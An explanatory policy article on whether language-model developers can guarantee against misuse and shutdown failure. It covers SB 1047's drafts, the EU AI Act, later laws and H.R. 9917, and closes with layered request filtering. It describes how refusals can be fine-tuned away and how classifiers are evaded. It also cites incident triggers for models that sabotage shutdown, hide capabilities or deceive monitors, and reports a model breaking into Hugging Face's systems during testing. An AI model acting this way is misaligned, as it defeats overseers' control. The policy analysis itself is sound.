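# Can developers guarantee that a deployed language model will not be misused and can be shut down?

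## The two promises and the argument against them

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply, such as an answer, a translation or software. A few companies develop the most powerful models. Lawmakers have asked these companies to prevent people from using a model to cause a catastrophe, such as a biological weapon attack, and to be able to shut the model down promptly if something goes wrong. California's legislature put both demands into SB 1047, a bill it passed in August 2024 and the governor vetoed the following month.

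Critics of such rules argue that no developer can promise either thing. People use language models in ways nobody planned, and outsiders obtain models and alter them. The strength of the critics' argument depends partly on exactly what a developer would promise, and partly on how companies build models and provide them to users.

### How developers train a model

Programmers set up a language model as a network of simple calculating units joined by a very large number of connections. Instead of writing rules for the model's behaviour, they use a training procedure to set the strength of each connection, a number called a weight. A finished model is, for practical purposes, a large file of weights plus a fairly standard program that runs them. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

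The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build a language model in stages. They first collect and clean an immense number of examples from across the internet, and can remove some of the material that contains dangerous knowledge. During pre-training, the model predicts what comes next at each point in the text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights when the prediction is off. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model with a broad knowledge of subjects including chemistry, computer security, cookery and tax law.

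A base model is not much use as an assistant, so developers train it further on smaller datasets chosen for the purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on examples of the answers they want. In reinforcement learning, people or other programs score its answers, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also train the model to refuse some requests at this stage. After enough examples, it usually declines politely when asked for help with a weapon.

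A trained refusal is therefore a pattern in the weights, like everything else the model has learned, not a separate line of code, and further training can weaken it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a trained model by exposing it to additional data. Fine-tuning costs far less than pre-training. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, which they generated with a stronger model.

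### How a model reaches its users

Suppose an imaginary company, Larkfield, has trained a model of this kind and offers it both as a hosted service and as a download.

Customers can reach Larkfield's hosted model in three ways. Larkfield runs a chat website on its own servers. It also sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model over a network. A firm that makes tax software, for instance, passes its customers' questions to Larkfield's model and shows them the answers under its own brand. That firm is a deployer, meaning that it builds the model into a product but never holds the weights. Finally, a cloud company runs the model on its own machines under a contract with Larkfield and sells access to its own clients. The cloud company then holds the weights, and what Larkfield can do about them depends on the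 contract.

Visitors to the website use what developers call a system, which is a model together with the software around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content processing. Larkfield's system includes classifiers, which are programs that label a request or an answer as allowed or forbidden. It also has user accounts, which Larkfield can suspend, and records of each account's requests.

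Larkfield posts the weights on a public site, where anyone can copy them and run them on their own computer or a rented one. Of the safeguards, the download includes only the trained refusals. The classifiers and accounts are separate from the weights and remain on Larkfield's servers. Nothing the downloader types passes through those servers.

People who receive a model by either route can also extend it. A downloader can fine-tune the weights. Both downloaders and API customers can connect the model to tools such as a web browser, a memory or a program that executes code, using software that engineers call scaffolding. With these tools, a model that could only write about a website can log in to it and place an order, even though its weights have not changed.

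Under SB 1047, a "post-training modification" included fine-tuning a model, giving it tools or data, removing its safeguards, and building it into other software. A "covered model derivative" could be an unmodified copy, an altered copy, or a copy combined with other software, with some limits on the scale of fine-tuning. Larkfield's derivatives would include the untouched file on a student's laptop, the version a hospital fine-tuned on its own records, and one that somebody built into a hacking tool.

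### What the developer would be promising

A promise to prevent misuse is incomplete unless it specifies whose misuse and which harms it covers. Misuse in the narrow sense means deliberately using the model to cause harm. The misusers might be only Larkfield's own customers, or they might also include the tax-software firm's customers, whom Larkfield has never dealt with, and a stranger who downloaded the weights and trained the refusals away. The developer's duty to take care under SB 1047 was broad, covering derivatives as well as the original model.

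On harms the bill was much narrower. It dealt with "critical harm", which meant

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, where the model conducts the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or damage on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the conduct would be a serious crime if a person did it;
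- other grave harms of comparable severity.

Critical harm did not include harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or harm from a combination of programs to which the model had contributed nothing material. Phishing, plagiarism and most fraud were also outside the list. The third item could happen without misuse, since a model could do the damage even if everyone around it meant well. In its strongest form, then, the promise would be that no copy of Larkfield's model, altered or not, in anyone's hands, will ever cause or materially enable a critical harm.

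The promise about shutdown depends on what must stop, who stops it, and how fast. Under SB 1047, a "full shutdown" meant stopping the model's training and the operation of the model and all derivatives under the developer's control. The developer had to have this capability before training began and be able to use it "promptly", a word the bill's list of definitions does not include. It also had to take into account, where appropriate, that a sudden stop might disrupt critical infrastructure. Some critics had in mind a stronger promise, that every running copy, anywhere, would stop when the developer gave the order. For Larkfield, the two promises differ only in whether they cover copies that others have downloaded.

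### Guarantees, failure rates and care

Either promise can also vary in strength. A guarantee, in the strict sense, is a promise that a stated failure will not happen under any use or modification, so a single counterexample breaks it, however many successes came before.

A measured failure rate is a weaker claim than a guarantee, and it is how engineers generally describe safeguards. Larkfield might report that its safeguards let through one in 10,000 harmful requests in a test. Ji, Goldstein and Lohn (2023) wrote in *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* that success may depend on how often a model produces undesirable text rather than whether it ever does, and that even the most advanced controls "cannot guarantee" it never will.

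A low success rate for misuse is not a guarantee against it, because people can try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in 10,000 and 10,000 attempts, that is about 63 percent. Real attempts are not independent, because a person who finds an input that works can reuse it and share it. A perfect test score is not a guarantee either. If Larkfield tries 3,000 harmful requests and all of them fail, the usual 95 percent upper confidence bound on the true success rate is still about one in 1,000, and that bound holds only for requests drawn from the same pool as the test.

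A duty of care is a different kind of commitment because it concerns the developer's conduct and not the result. Reasonable care, the standard in the final text of SB 1047, means taking the precautions that a prudent person would take. Larkfield could meet that standard and still see somebody misuse its model, or ignore it for years and, by luck, see no misuse. One critic, the computer scientist Andrew Ng, objected to an earlier draft in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, arguing that a developer cannot know today what a future jury will regard as reasonable. His objection is about legal uncertainty and would stand even if the safeguards worked very well, whereas the argument that follows is about guarantees.

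### The argument, step by step

No single critic sets it out in quite this form, but the pieces recur across the letters and essays against SB 1047:

1. A guarantee has to hold for every use of the model and for every version of it.
2. Nobody can foresee every use.
3. People outside the company can change the model.
4. The company cannot reach copies that it does not hold.
5. Therefore the company can guarantee neither that nobody will misuse the model nor that it can shut the model down.

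The opening premise reflects many critics' reading of the bill. R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, which addressed an earlier version, objected that developers would have to guarantee, before training a model, that nobody could misuse it for various harmful purposes. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) disputes that reading.

The premise about foresight rests on the generality of Larkfield's model, which people can put to uses of their own, whereas a bridge or a drug has an intended use. In a Fortune opinion piece, *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm…* (2024), the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called it impossible for each developer "to predict every possible use of their model". To conclude from this that developers can't guarantee against misuse, critics must also assume, though they tend not to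 say so, that safeguards stop only the uses their designers had in mind, or uses close to them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) gives a version of the argument that applies even when the misuse is foreseeable. Everyone can foresee that criminals will ask a language model to write phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link. But the text of such an email may be ordinary, such as a reminder about a deadline with a link at the bottom. The harmful content is on the linked web page, which the model never receives. A model that refused all such requests would have to refuse to write emails. On this view, knowing the kind of misuse in advance does not help much, because the request does not contain the information needed to tell whether it is malicious.

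The third premise follows from how models work. Further training can undo a refusal that developers trained into the weights, and scaffolding can add abilities that the model did not have when Larkfield tested it. The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that favours open development, complained in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that fine-tuning and similar changes "could introduce almost anything to the model". Larkfield's tests before release would therefore have covered a different system from the one that did the harm.

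*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, states that once a developer has released such a model, nobody can recall it. Larkfield can delete the file from the public site, but the copy on the student's laptop will remain. The AI Alliance asked how a developer could operate a shutdown switch on a model that third parties had already downloaded.

### Two conclusions on different premises

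Step 5 joins two conclusions that depend on different facts. This is easiest to see by varying what Larkfield sells.

Suppose Larkfield withdraws the download before anyone has copied the weights, and offers only the hosted service. Unless someone steals the weights, every copy is then on its own servers or its partner's, and outsiders can retrain the model only if Larkfield sells that as a service. The argument against a misuse guarantee still holds, because customers still ask for things nobody anticipated and connect the model to tools, and a phishing email still looks like any other email. But the argument against a shutdown guarantee no longer holds. Larkfield can switch off the servers without knowing what the tax firm's customers are asking, and this works whether the model on them is the original or a fine-tuned version.

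Now suppose the reverse, however unrealistic. Larkfield offers only the download, but it has foreseen every use and made the weights impossible to alter, so no copy ever helps with a critical harm. The objection about misuse would no longer apply, but Larkfield still could not shut down the copy on the student's laptop.

The conclusion about misuse therefore depends mainly on unforeseen uses and on changes made by outsiders. Copies that Larkfield cannot reach make misuse harder to prevent, because Larkfield cannot repair a faulty safeguard in a file it does not hold, but the argument does not need them. The conclusion about shutdown depends almost entirely on those copies.

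Critics did not always keep to this division or agree about the switch. Li treated the switch as a separate objection from unpredictable uses, but her worry was that programmers would hesitate to build on a downloaded model if someone might delete it. That worry assumes a switch that works on other people's machines, which the AI Alliance doubted anyone could build.

Both conclusions share the first premise, that the promise covers every use and every version. Unlike the other premises, this one is about what lawmakers demanded, so it has to be checked against the wording of the bills and laws rather than by experiments on a model. If the shutdown promise covers only copies that Larkfield controls, the copy on the student's laptop is not a counterexample. If the law requires only reasonable care to prevent misuse, a single successful misuse is not a counterexample either.

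## What the laws and bills require

California's legislators rewrote SB 1047 several times in 2024, and many of the changes dealt with points critics had raised, so an objection that was fair in April could be out of date by September. Three versions show most of the changes: the text of 20 March, the text an Assembly committee considered on 18 June, and the enrolled text, the final wording that both houses passed at the end of August.

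| | March 2024 | June 2024 | August 2024 (enrolled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations in training, or similar performance | More than 10^26 operations, costing more than $100 million | Same as June |
| Standard on misuse | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, or adopt safeguards | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
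| An outsider's cheap fine-tune | Counted in judging the original model | A derivative | Outside the fine-tuning clause |
| What the developer must be able to stop | The model and its derivatives | Training, the model, and derivatives "controlled by a developer" | Training, and only models and derivatives "controlled by a developer" |

An operation is a single arithmetic step. From 2027 a state agency would have set the number of operations, while the $100 million floor would have changed only with inflation.

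### From excluding the possibility to taking care

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis of the March version, describes the strictest of the three standards. Before training a model, a developer had to work out whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which required it to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A hazardous capability meant the ability to enable roughly the harms on the critical-harm list, in a way that would be significantly harder without the model. The developer had to leave a margin for safety, and a capability counted even if it would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. The developer then certified the result under penalty of perjury.

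This would have required Larkfield to predict what skilled strangers could one day do with a model that did not yet exist. If every developer had been required to sign, critics could fairly have said that it was effectively a guarantee.

But no developer had to sign. One that couldn't make the determination could still train its model if it protected the model against intruders, built a shutdown capability and followed a written safety protocol, so long as no unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. After training, it could test the model and try again to make the determination. If it still couldn't, it could release the model with reasonable safeguards, again so long as no unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. A developer had to meet the strict wording only to be exempt from these other duties. A developer that signed in good faith but was wrong stayed within the law if it reported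 the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the remaining requirements.

Another March provision came closer to an absolute requirement. Developers without the exemption had to keep reviewing their safeguards, as far as was "reasonably necessary", to ensure that the model or its users "cannot remove or bypass them". On its own, "cannot" would require a guarantee, but "reasonably necessary" weakens that requirement. It is hard to say by how much, and a court would have had to decide.

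In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) proposed removing the exemption, so that every developer of a covered model would have the same duties. Each developer's safety protocol would have to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model or derivative posing an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. Auditors use "reasonable assurance" to mean a high level of confidence that falls short of certainty. The requirement also covered only unreasonable risks, so a developer would not have to show that the risk was zero.

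The June wording was still demanding in one respect, because the protocol had to identify specific tests that would be *sufficient* to provide the assurance, for derivatives as well as for the original. Meeting this standard depended partly on whether the science of testing could provide such tests, which a developer does not control, however carefully it works.

The August amendments replaced assurance with reasonable care. This brought the bill close to a duty that Californians already had, since the state's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries caused by their want of ordinary care. The enrolled text of the California Legislature lists four considerations for judging a developer's care:

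- the quality of its safety protocol;
- how faithfully it followed the protocol;
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of comparably powerful models;
- how rigorously it investigated, documented and managed the risk of critical harm.

All four factors were relevant "but not conclusive", and all concerned what the developer did. The list did not include whether somebody had misused the model, although a victim's injury would lead to many of the lawsuits.

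Other provisions allowed for the possibility that safeguards would fail, which would make little sense in a law that required them never to fail. Each year a senior officer had to sign a statement that included an assessment of the risk that following the protocol "may be insufficient to prevent" critical harm. A developer also had to report a critical failure of its technical or administrative controls within 72 hours.

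The prohibition on offering a model to the public had the same limit, applying only if there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. For a violation that caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just above the $100 million floor, the maximum penalties were about $10 million and $30 million, in addition to any damages.

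### Which altered copies counted

The argument from third-party changes depends on which altered copies the law would have made the developer responsible for. Under the enrolled text, derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, copies with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning," and some, but not all, fine-tuned copies.

Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model and took on a developer's duties. If the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million but used no more than 3×10^25 operations, the result was a derivative of the original model. Fine-tuning that cost $10 million or less produced neither.

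At the ratio implied by the main threshold, $100 million for 10^26 operations, a $10 million fine-tuning job would use about 10^25 operations, and a job of 3×10^25 operations would cost about $30 million. Only jobs in that narrow range would have made a copy a derivative because of its fine-tuning. Hardly any hospital would spend that much to adapt Larkfield's model to its own records, so the hospital's version would probably not have been a derivative under this clause. A copy whose refusals somebody had cheaply trained away would probably not have been one either.

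A lawyer might still have argued that the hospital's version counted as a derivative once the hospital had built it into its records system, because it was then a copy combined with other software. The text does not make clear whether that clause covered a copy that somebody had also fine-tuned. The question did not arise under the June version, which set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. Any fine-tune of up to 3×10^25 operations produced a derivative.

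The $10 million floor relieved the original developer less than it might seem. Critical harm meant harm "caused or materially enabled by a covered model or covered model derivative", and Larkfield's original was still a covered model. If a stranger downloaded it, removed its refusals and used it in an attack, a prosecutor could argue that the original had materially enabled the harm. The safety protocol also had to explain in detail how Larkfield's tests dealt with post-training modifications, including cheap fine-tuning. Larkfield therefore had to study and take care over the risk that outsiders would change the model, but it did not have to promise that nobody would.

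The definition of critical harm also narrowed. In June it included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage. By August it covered such an attack only if the model conducted it or provided "precise instructions" for it. The enrolled text also required that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model have caused or materially enabled the harm. Because release counted, publishing the weights did not by itself end a developer's responsibility.

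### What the developer had to be able to stop

The shutdown duty was broad at first. The Senate committee's summary of the March text describes it as the capability to enact "a full shutdown or a 'kill switch'" and does not limit it to copies the developer controls. A company that had published its model's weights could reasonably wonder whether it was breaking the law from the day of release.

In June, the Assembly committee's analysis assured readers that developers needed shutdown capabilities only for models "they themselves control", and that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". But the definition in the same document listed the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and all derivatives controlled by a developer. The requirement of developer control applied only to derivatives.

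The bill classed unmodified copies, such as the one on the student's laptop, as derivatives. Larkfield does not control that copy, so on the committee's reading the duty did not cover it. But the copy is also, in ordinary speech, a covered model, and the entry for covered models was not limited to those the developer controls. The committee's reading was probably the better one, since otherwise the limit on derivatives would have had little purpose, though a cautious company lawyer would still have wanted the bill to state it explicitly.

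The enrolled text also limited the entry for covered models to those "controlled by a developer", which excluded a model on the student's laptop.

The duties on misuse and computer security were qualified by words such as "reasonable", but the remaining duty to have a prompt shutdown capability was not. A developer whose shutdown capability failed when needed would have been in breach, however hard it had worked on it. The safety protocol also had to describe in detail the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down.

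The bill did not define "controlled", which would have mattered in borderline cases. For instance, whether Larkfield controls the copy at its cloud partner would presumably depend on their contract. Larkfield has no practical control over a stolen copy, but the bill separately required reasonable cybersecurity to prevent theft and a report to the Attorney General if one occurred.

Legislators also included a shutdown duty for operators of large computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have needed to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or operate models. In June this duty had covered only resources used for training. With the change, the operator would have been able to shut down a modified copy that someone was running at very large scale on rented machines, though the model's developer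 would not.

### The critics and the text in front of them

The complaint in R Street's coalition letter, that developers would have to guarantee before training that nobody could misuse a model, fits the March text best. It is a fair, or nearly fair, description of the positive safety determination, but it describes the bill as a whole poorly because a developer could decline to make the determination and follow the other route. The determination was gone after June, so repeating the complaint in its original form after that was a mistake.

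The AI Alliance complained that fine-tuning could introduce almost anything into a model. This was a strong objection to the June text, which required the original developer to give reasonable assurance about derivatives that anyone could produce for a small sum. The August changes weakened this objection by raising the amount someone had to spend on fine-tuning before a copy became a derivative, and by requiring care instead of assurance. The Alliance also asked how to operate a shutdown switch on a downloaded copy, which was a good question while the definition was unclear, but the enrolled text did not require anyone to do this.

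Fei-Fei Li published her Fortune article in early August 2024, when the standard was still reasonable assurance. She was right that no developer can foresee every use of a model, but none of the three versions of the bill required this, because they all covered only a short list of catastrophes. Her fear that programmers' downloaded models would be switched off was harder to defend, because the Assembly committee had by then explicitly rejected that reading, though the bill's loose definition of shutdown partly excused it.

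In the same week, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the U.S. House of Representatives, wrote to State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill. She argued that the bill was premature because the methods and standards for testing these models were still immature, and that it focused on speculative catastrophes at the expense of harms already visible. After the August amendments, her first objection still applied more than the objection about guarantees did. Even under the reasonable care standard, the bill required a developer to set up a testing procedure and consider guidance from federal standards bodies, and a court would have had to judge the result against standards that were still being written.

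Wiener replied that the shutdown duty did not extend to models that had left their developer's possession. On misuse, the most useful reply came in a joint letter from the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. They pointed out that SB 1047 created no licensing system, relied on companies' own assessments of risk, and did not hold companies strictly liable for a catastrophe. Strict liability makes a company pay for a harm however careful it was, which is roughly what a lawmaker would choose to hold developers to a guarantee.

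Brookings disputed the claim that the bill required developers to guarantee against misuse, but conceded that the shutdown wording had been ambiguous. Both judgments seem right. The critics who spoke of guarantees treated the strictest phrase in an early draft as if it were the whole misuse requirement. But the drafters did define shutdown in a way that careful readers could interpret in two ways, and the critics' alarm helped get the definition fixed.

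### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly to its criteria for which models to regulate. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill's standards did not depend on whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, so even the basic functions of a large model would have to meet strict standards.

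These are objections to a threshold based on size. They do not depend on the claim that developers would have had to promise the impossible, and Newsom would have vetoed the bill even if its wording on shutdown had been perfect. He said he agreed with the need to act before a catastrophe.

### Reporting laws in California and New York

A year later California enacted SB 53. New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025, and its legislature replaced it with an amended version in March 2026. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law includes SB 1047's shutdown duty.

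The two states kept a requirement that developers of the most powerful models report critical safety incidents, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how lawmakers have provided for stopping AI systems. Developers who don't report can face civil penalties. Both laws describe one kind of incident in the same words: a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The state would then learn that a model had worked against its developer's controls, but neither law gives the state power to have the model stopped or requires the developer to be able to stop it.

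Federal law provided no such power either. When the U.S. government wanted to cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used an export-control directive.

### The European Union's two levels

The EU AI Act legally requires that some AI systems can be stopped, but this requirement mostly applies to products rather than to the language models inside them. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment and medical devices. Providers must build these systems so that the person overseeing them can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and halt them in a safe state. Article 26 requires deployers to suspend use when they have reason to consider that the system presents a risk of the kind the Act describes.

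If a manufacturer builds Larkfield's model into a high-risk medical product and sells it to the hospital, the manufacturer must supply the stop function, and the hospital's staff must be able to use it. The stop function shuts down the hospital's product, but Larkfield's model keeps running for everyone else.

The strongest language in this part of the Act is in a recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede the binding articles. It refers to built-in operational constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself". That is close to absolute, but it concerns a system overriding human control, not a user with bad intentions or a programmer retraining the model.

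Article 93 of the Act allows the European Commission to require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act defines a recall of an AI system as any measure *aiming* to return the system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. If the same definition applies to models, Larkfield would have to try to retrieve its published weights but would not have to succeed.

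Companies may sign a code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories undertake not to release a model if they themselves judge its systemic risks unacceptable, or to restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary. The code also lists loss of control among the risks to assess, and describes it as people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Perez observes that the Act poorly connects market withdrawal with the stop button that Article 14 requires, since market authorities can order a system off the market but no public authority may press the button.

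### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez examined forty instruments for governing AI to see how common stopping duties are. They included statutes, government orders, international agreements, technical standards and company policies from the United States, Europe, China, Korea, Vietnam and elsewhere. Seven contained at least one of three binding provisions: a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, or a requirement to build in the capacity to halt. These were the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese sets of measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's AI law.

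Thirteen of the forty are American state statutes about companion chatbots, which mostly deal with disclosure and with users in distress. Counting those thirteen as one would give seven out of 28. Perez also doesn't claim to have covered every jurisdiction. The count is a good guide to AI-specific law but a weaker one to all the legal means of stopping a machine, because he left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes.

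Only three of the seven, those of the European Union and Vietnam and Korea's older framework act, provide a way to stop a system in operation. California's AI Transparency Act is included because it requires a provider to revoke a licence within 96 hours if it knows that the licensee has altered a system so that it can no longer carry a required disclosure about the origin of its content. The licensee must then stop using the system, but everyone else's copies keep running. The Chinese measures allow regulators to have a service suspended in some circumstances.

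Under Korea's older act, the science and technology minister may recommend that developers adopt an emergency shutdown, but the act does not require them to. The head of any central government agency may still demand that developers activate one to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and anyone who receives the demand must comply unless there is good cause not to. Vietnam's law is more complete. After a serious incident, developers and providers must take technical measures to fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can also require suspension or recall.

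Company policies add few binding requirements. In their safety frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind pledge to delay or forgo developing or deploying a dangerous model. As Perez reads them, none of the three frameworks provides for halting a model that is already running.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in Congress takes up the shutdown half of SB 1047. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the draft that Lieu's office posted, focuses on the ability to shut systems down and contains no general duty to prevent misuse.

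The bill would cover only systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at market prices. It would apply to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a programmatic interface, hosted service or similar mechanism, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial use would be exempt.

The bill would probably not cover a company that only published weights for download, since a download is not much like a hosted service. Larkfield, which offers its model both for download and as a hosted service, would be covered if its revenue were high enough. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions by rule every year, taking into account how companies make model weights available, so the bill's coverage of open-weight developers could change without a new vote in Congress.

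Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to

- stop inference, which means running the trained model to produce answers;
- terminate users' access;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that poses certain risks, including a violation of law or of the terms of service;
- shut the system down.

Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company, not government officials, would remain responsible for carrying out any order, and that Homeland Security would get no direct access to the company's servers.

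An order requires a "covered incident", of which there are four kinds. The first is sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down. The second is conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage, a much lower threshold than SB 1047's $500 million. The third is a system concealing its capabilities or actions from monitoring. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator never intended. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights without authorisation.

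The loss-of-control trigger is very broad. It sets no minimum level of damage, and on a literal reading an AI office assistant that pursued a trivial unintended goal might qualify. The main limit is that the order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. In writing the rules on shutdown capability, the Secretary would also have to consider graduated responses, from slowing a system down or disabling one of its capabilities to suspending it, shutting it down, or switching to a backup or an earlier version.

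The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes orders against a system "that can cause catastrophic harm". The draft bill is narrower because the Secretary must determine that an incident has already occurred, not just that the system is capable of causing such harm. It is also wider, because the incident need not have hurt anyone.

After an order, the company would have to act as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and the system's operating data, notify users where it could, and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then check. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.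 Penalties would be up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A minor or technical violation would not count if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it.

The draft bill requires companies to be able to shut a system down, but it does not define shutdown or limit the duty to copies that the company controls. The California legislature closed this gap in 2024. Because the bill is aimed at hosted services, officials would most naturally apply it to a company's own servers. But if a company like Larkfield offers both a hosted service and a download of the same model, it is unclear whether the company must also be able to shut down the copy on the student's laptop.

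Critics have mostly raised other doubts. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of R Street thought it very unlikely that the government could use such a law to deal with cyber intrusions immediately. He also expected companies to treat the federal standard as a "false baseline of safety", meeting it and doing no more. The draft gives his first prediction some support, because an order must wait for a formal determination and consultation with two other parts of the government. But the prediction is a weak objection to the duty to maintain a switch, because a company could use the switch on its own before any order arrived. His second worry could apply to almost any minimum standard, and he offers no evidence that companies would otherwise do better.

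The bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) might not cover the Hugging Face breach, the event that led its sponsors to introduce it. The bill covers only incidents that occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The breach began inside such a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. Lawyers could argue that the incident was no longer part of the test once the model reached another company's systems.

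At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, the newly elected House Democratic caucus chair, wanted a vote before the outgoing Congress ended in early January. If he doesn't get one, he can reintroduce the bill in the next Congress, where his party will have majorities in both chambers.

### How close any of these texts came to a guarantee

No law or bill described here required developers to guarantee that a model would not be misused before releasing it. California's March 2024 draft came closest, with a certificate that would have been very hard to sign honestly, but developers could release a model without it. Later versions of the California bill addressed unreasonable risk, and the European code lets companies judge which risks are acceptable.

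A second federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is even further from requiring a guarantee. Under its definition, a developer acceptably mitigates catastrophic risk by doing enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. A developer could meet that standard while admitting that some catastrophic risk remained. The bill may change. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, was reworking it to add disclosure and audit requirements and to leave stricter state laws in place.

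SB 1047 as passed, Article 14 of the EU AI Act and H.R. 9917 all call for a working ability to stop the model or system, and a company that lacked one could not excuse itself by showing that it had tried. This duty is much closer to a guarantee than anything these texts contain on misuse. SB 1047 limited it to copies the developer controls, and Article 14 limits it to the particular system being overseen, while H.R. 9917 does not state a limit.

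Neither the final SB 1047 nor the laws that followed it required a promise covering every use and every version of a model, so the critics' first premise was mistaken. A single successful misuse would not show that a developer had violated the bill or the laws, though it might well prompt an inquiry into how careful the developer had been. If a shutdown switch had failed on Larkfield's own servers, Larkfield would have breached SB 1047.

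## Filtering requests and answers on a hosted model

A developer that wanted to show reasonable care under SB 1047 would probably have started with its filters. Filters are most likely to work on a hosted model, where Larkfield can check every request and answer and replace a weak filter soon after somebody finds the weakness.

### The path of one request

Suppose someone uses the tax firm's software to ask how to make a nerve agent, and the software forwards the question to Larkfield. Larkfield then has four chances to stop that person from getting a useful answer, or at least from getting more.

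The request goes first to an input classifier, usually a smaller language model that the developer has fine-tuned to score text for harm. If the score exceeds Larkfield's threshold, the user gets a refusal and the main model never runs. This would probably stop a plainly worded question about nerve agents. But the classifier scores the request before there is an answer to check. People can word a request so that its real meaning becomes clear only when the main model starts working on it, and a small classifier may miss that meaning.

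The main model may still refuse a request that the classifier let through. It is more capable than the classifier, so it can recognise some disguised requests that the classifier missed. But its refusals are most reliable for requests that resemble those it was trained to refuse, so someone who finds an unusual enough wording may get an answer.

If the model does answer, an output classifier checks the text as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. Many harmful answers look harmful however the user asked for them, so this layer catches some that the earlier layers missed. It does badly when the meaning of an answer depends on the question. For example, "Yes, the second one" could be advice about wallpaper or about poisons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how testers exploited this weakness in an earlier system at Anthropic,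 which makes the Claude models. The team replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the request.

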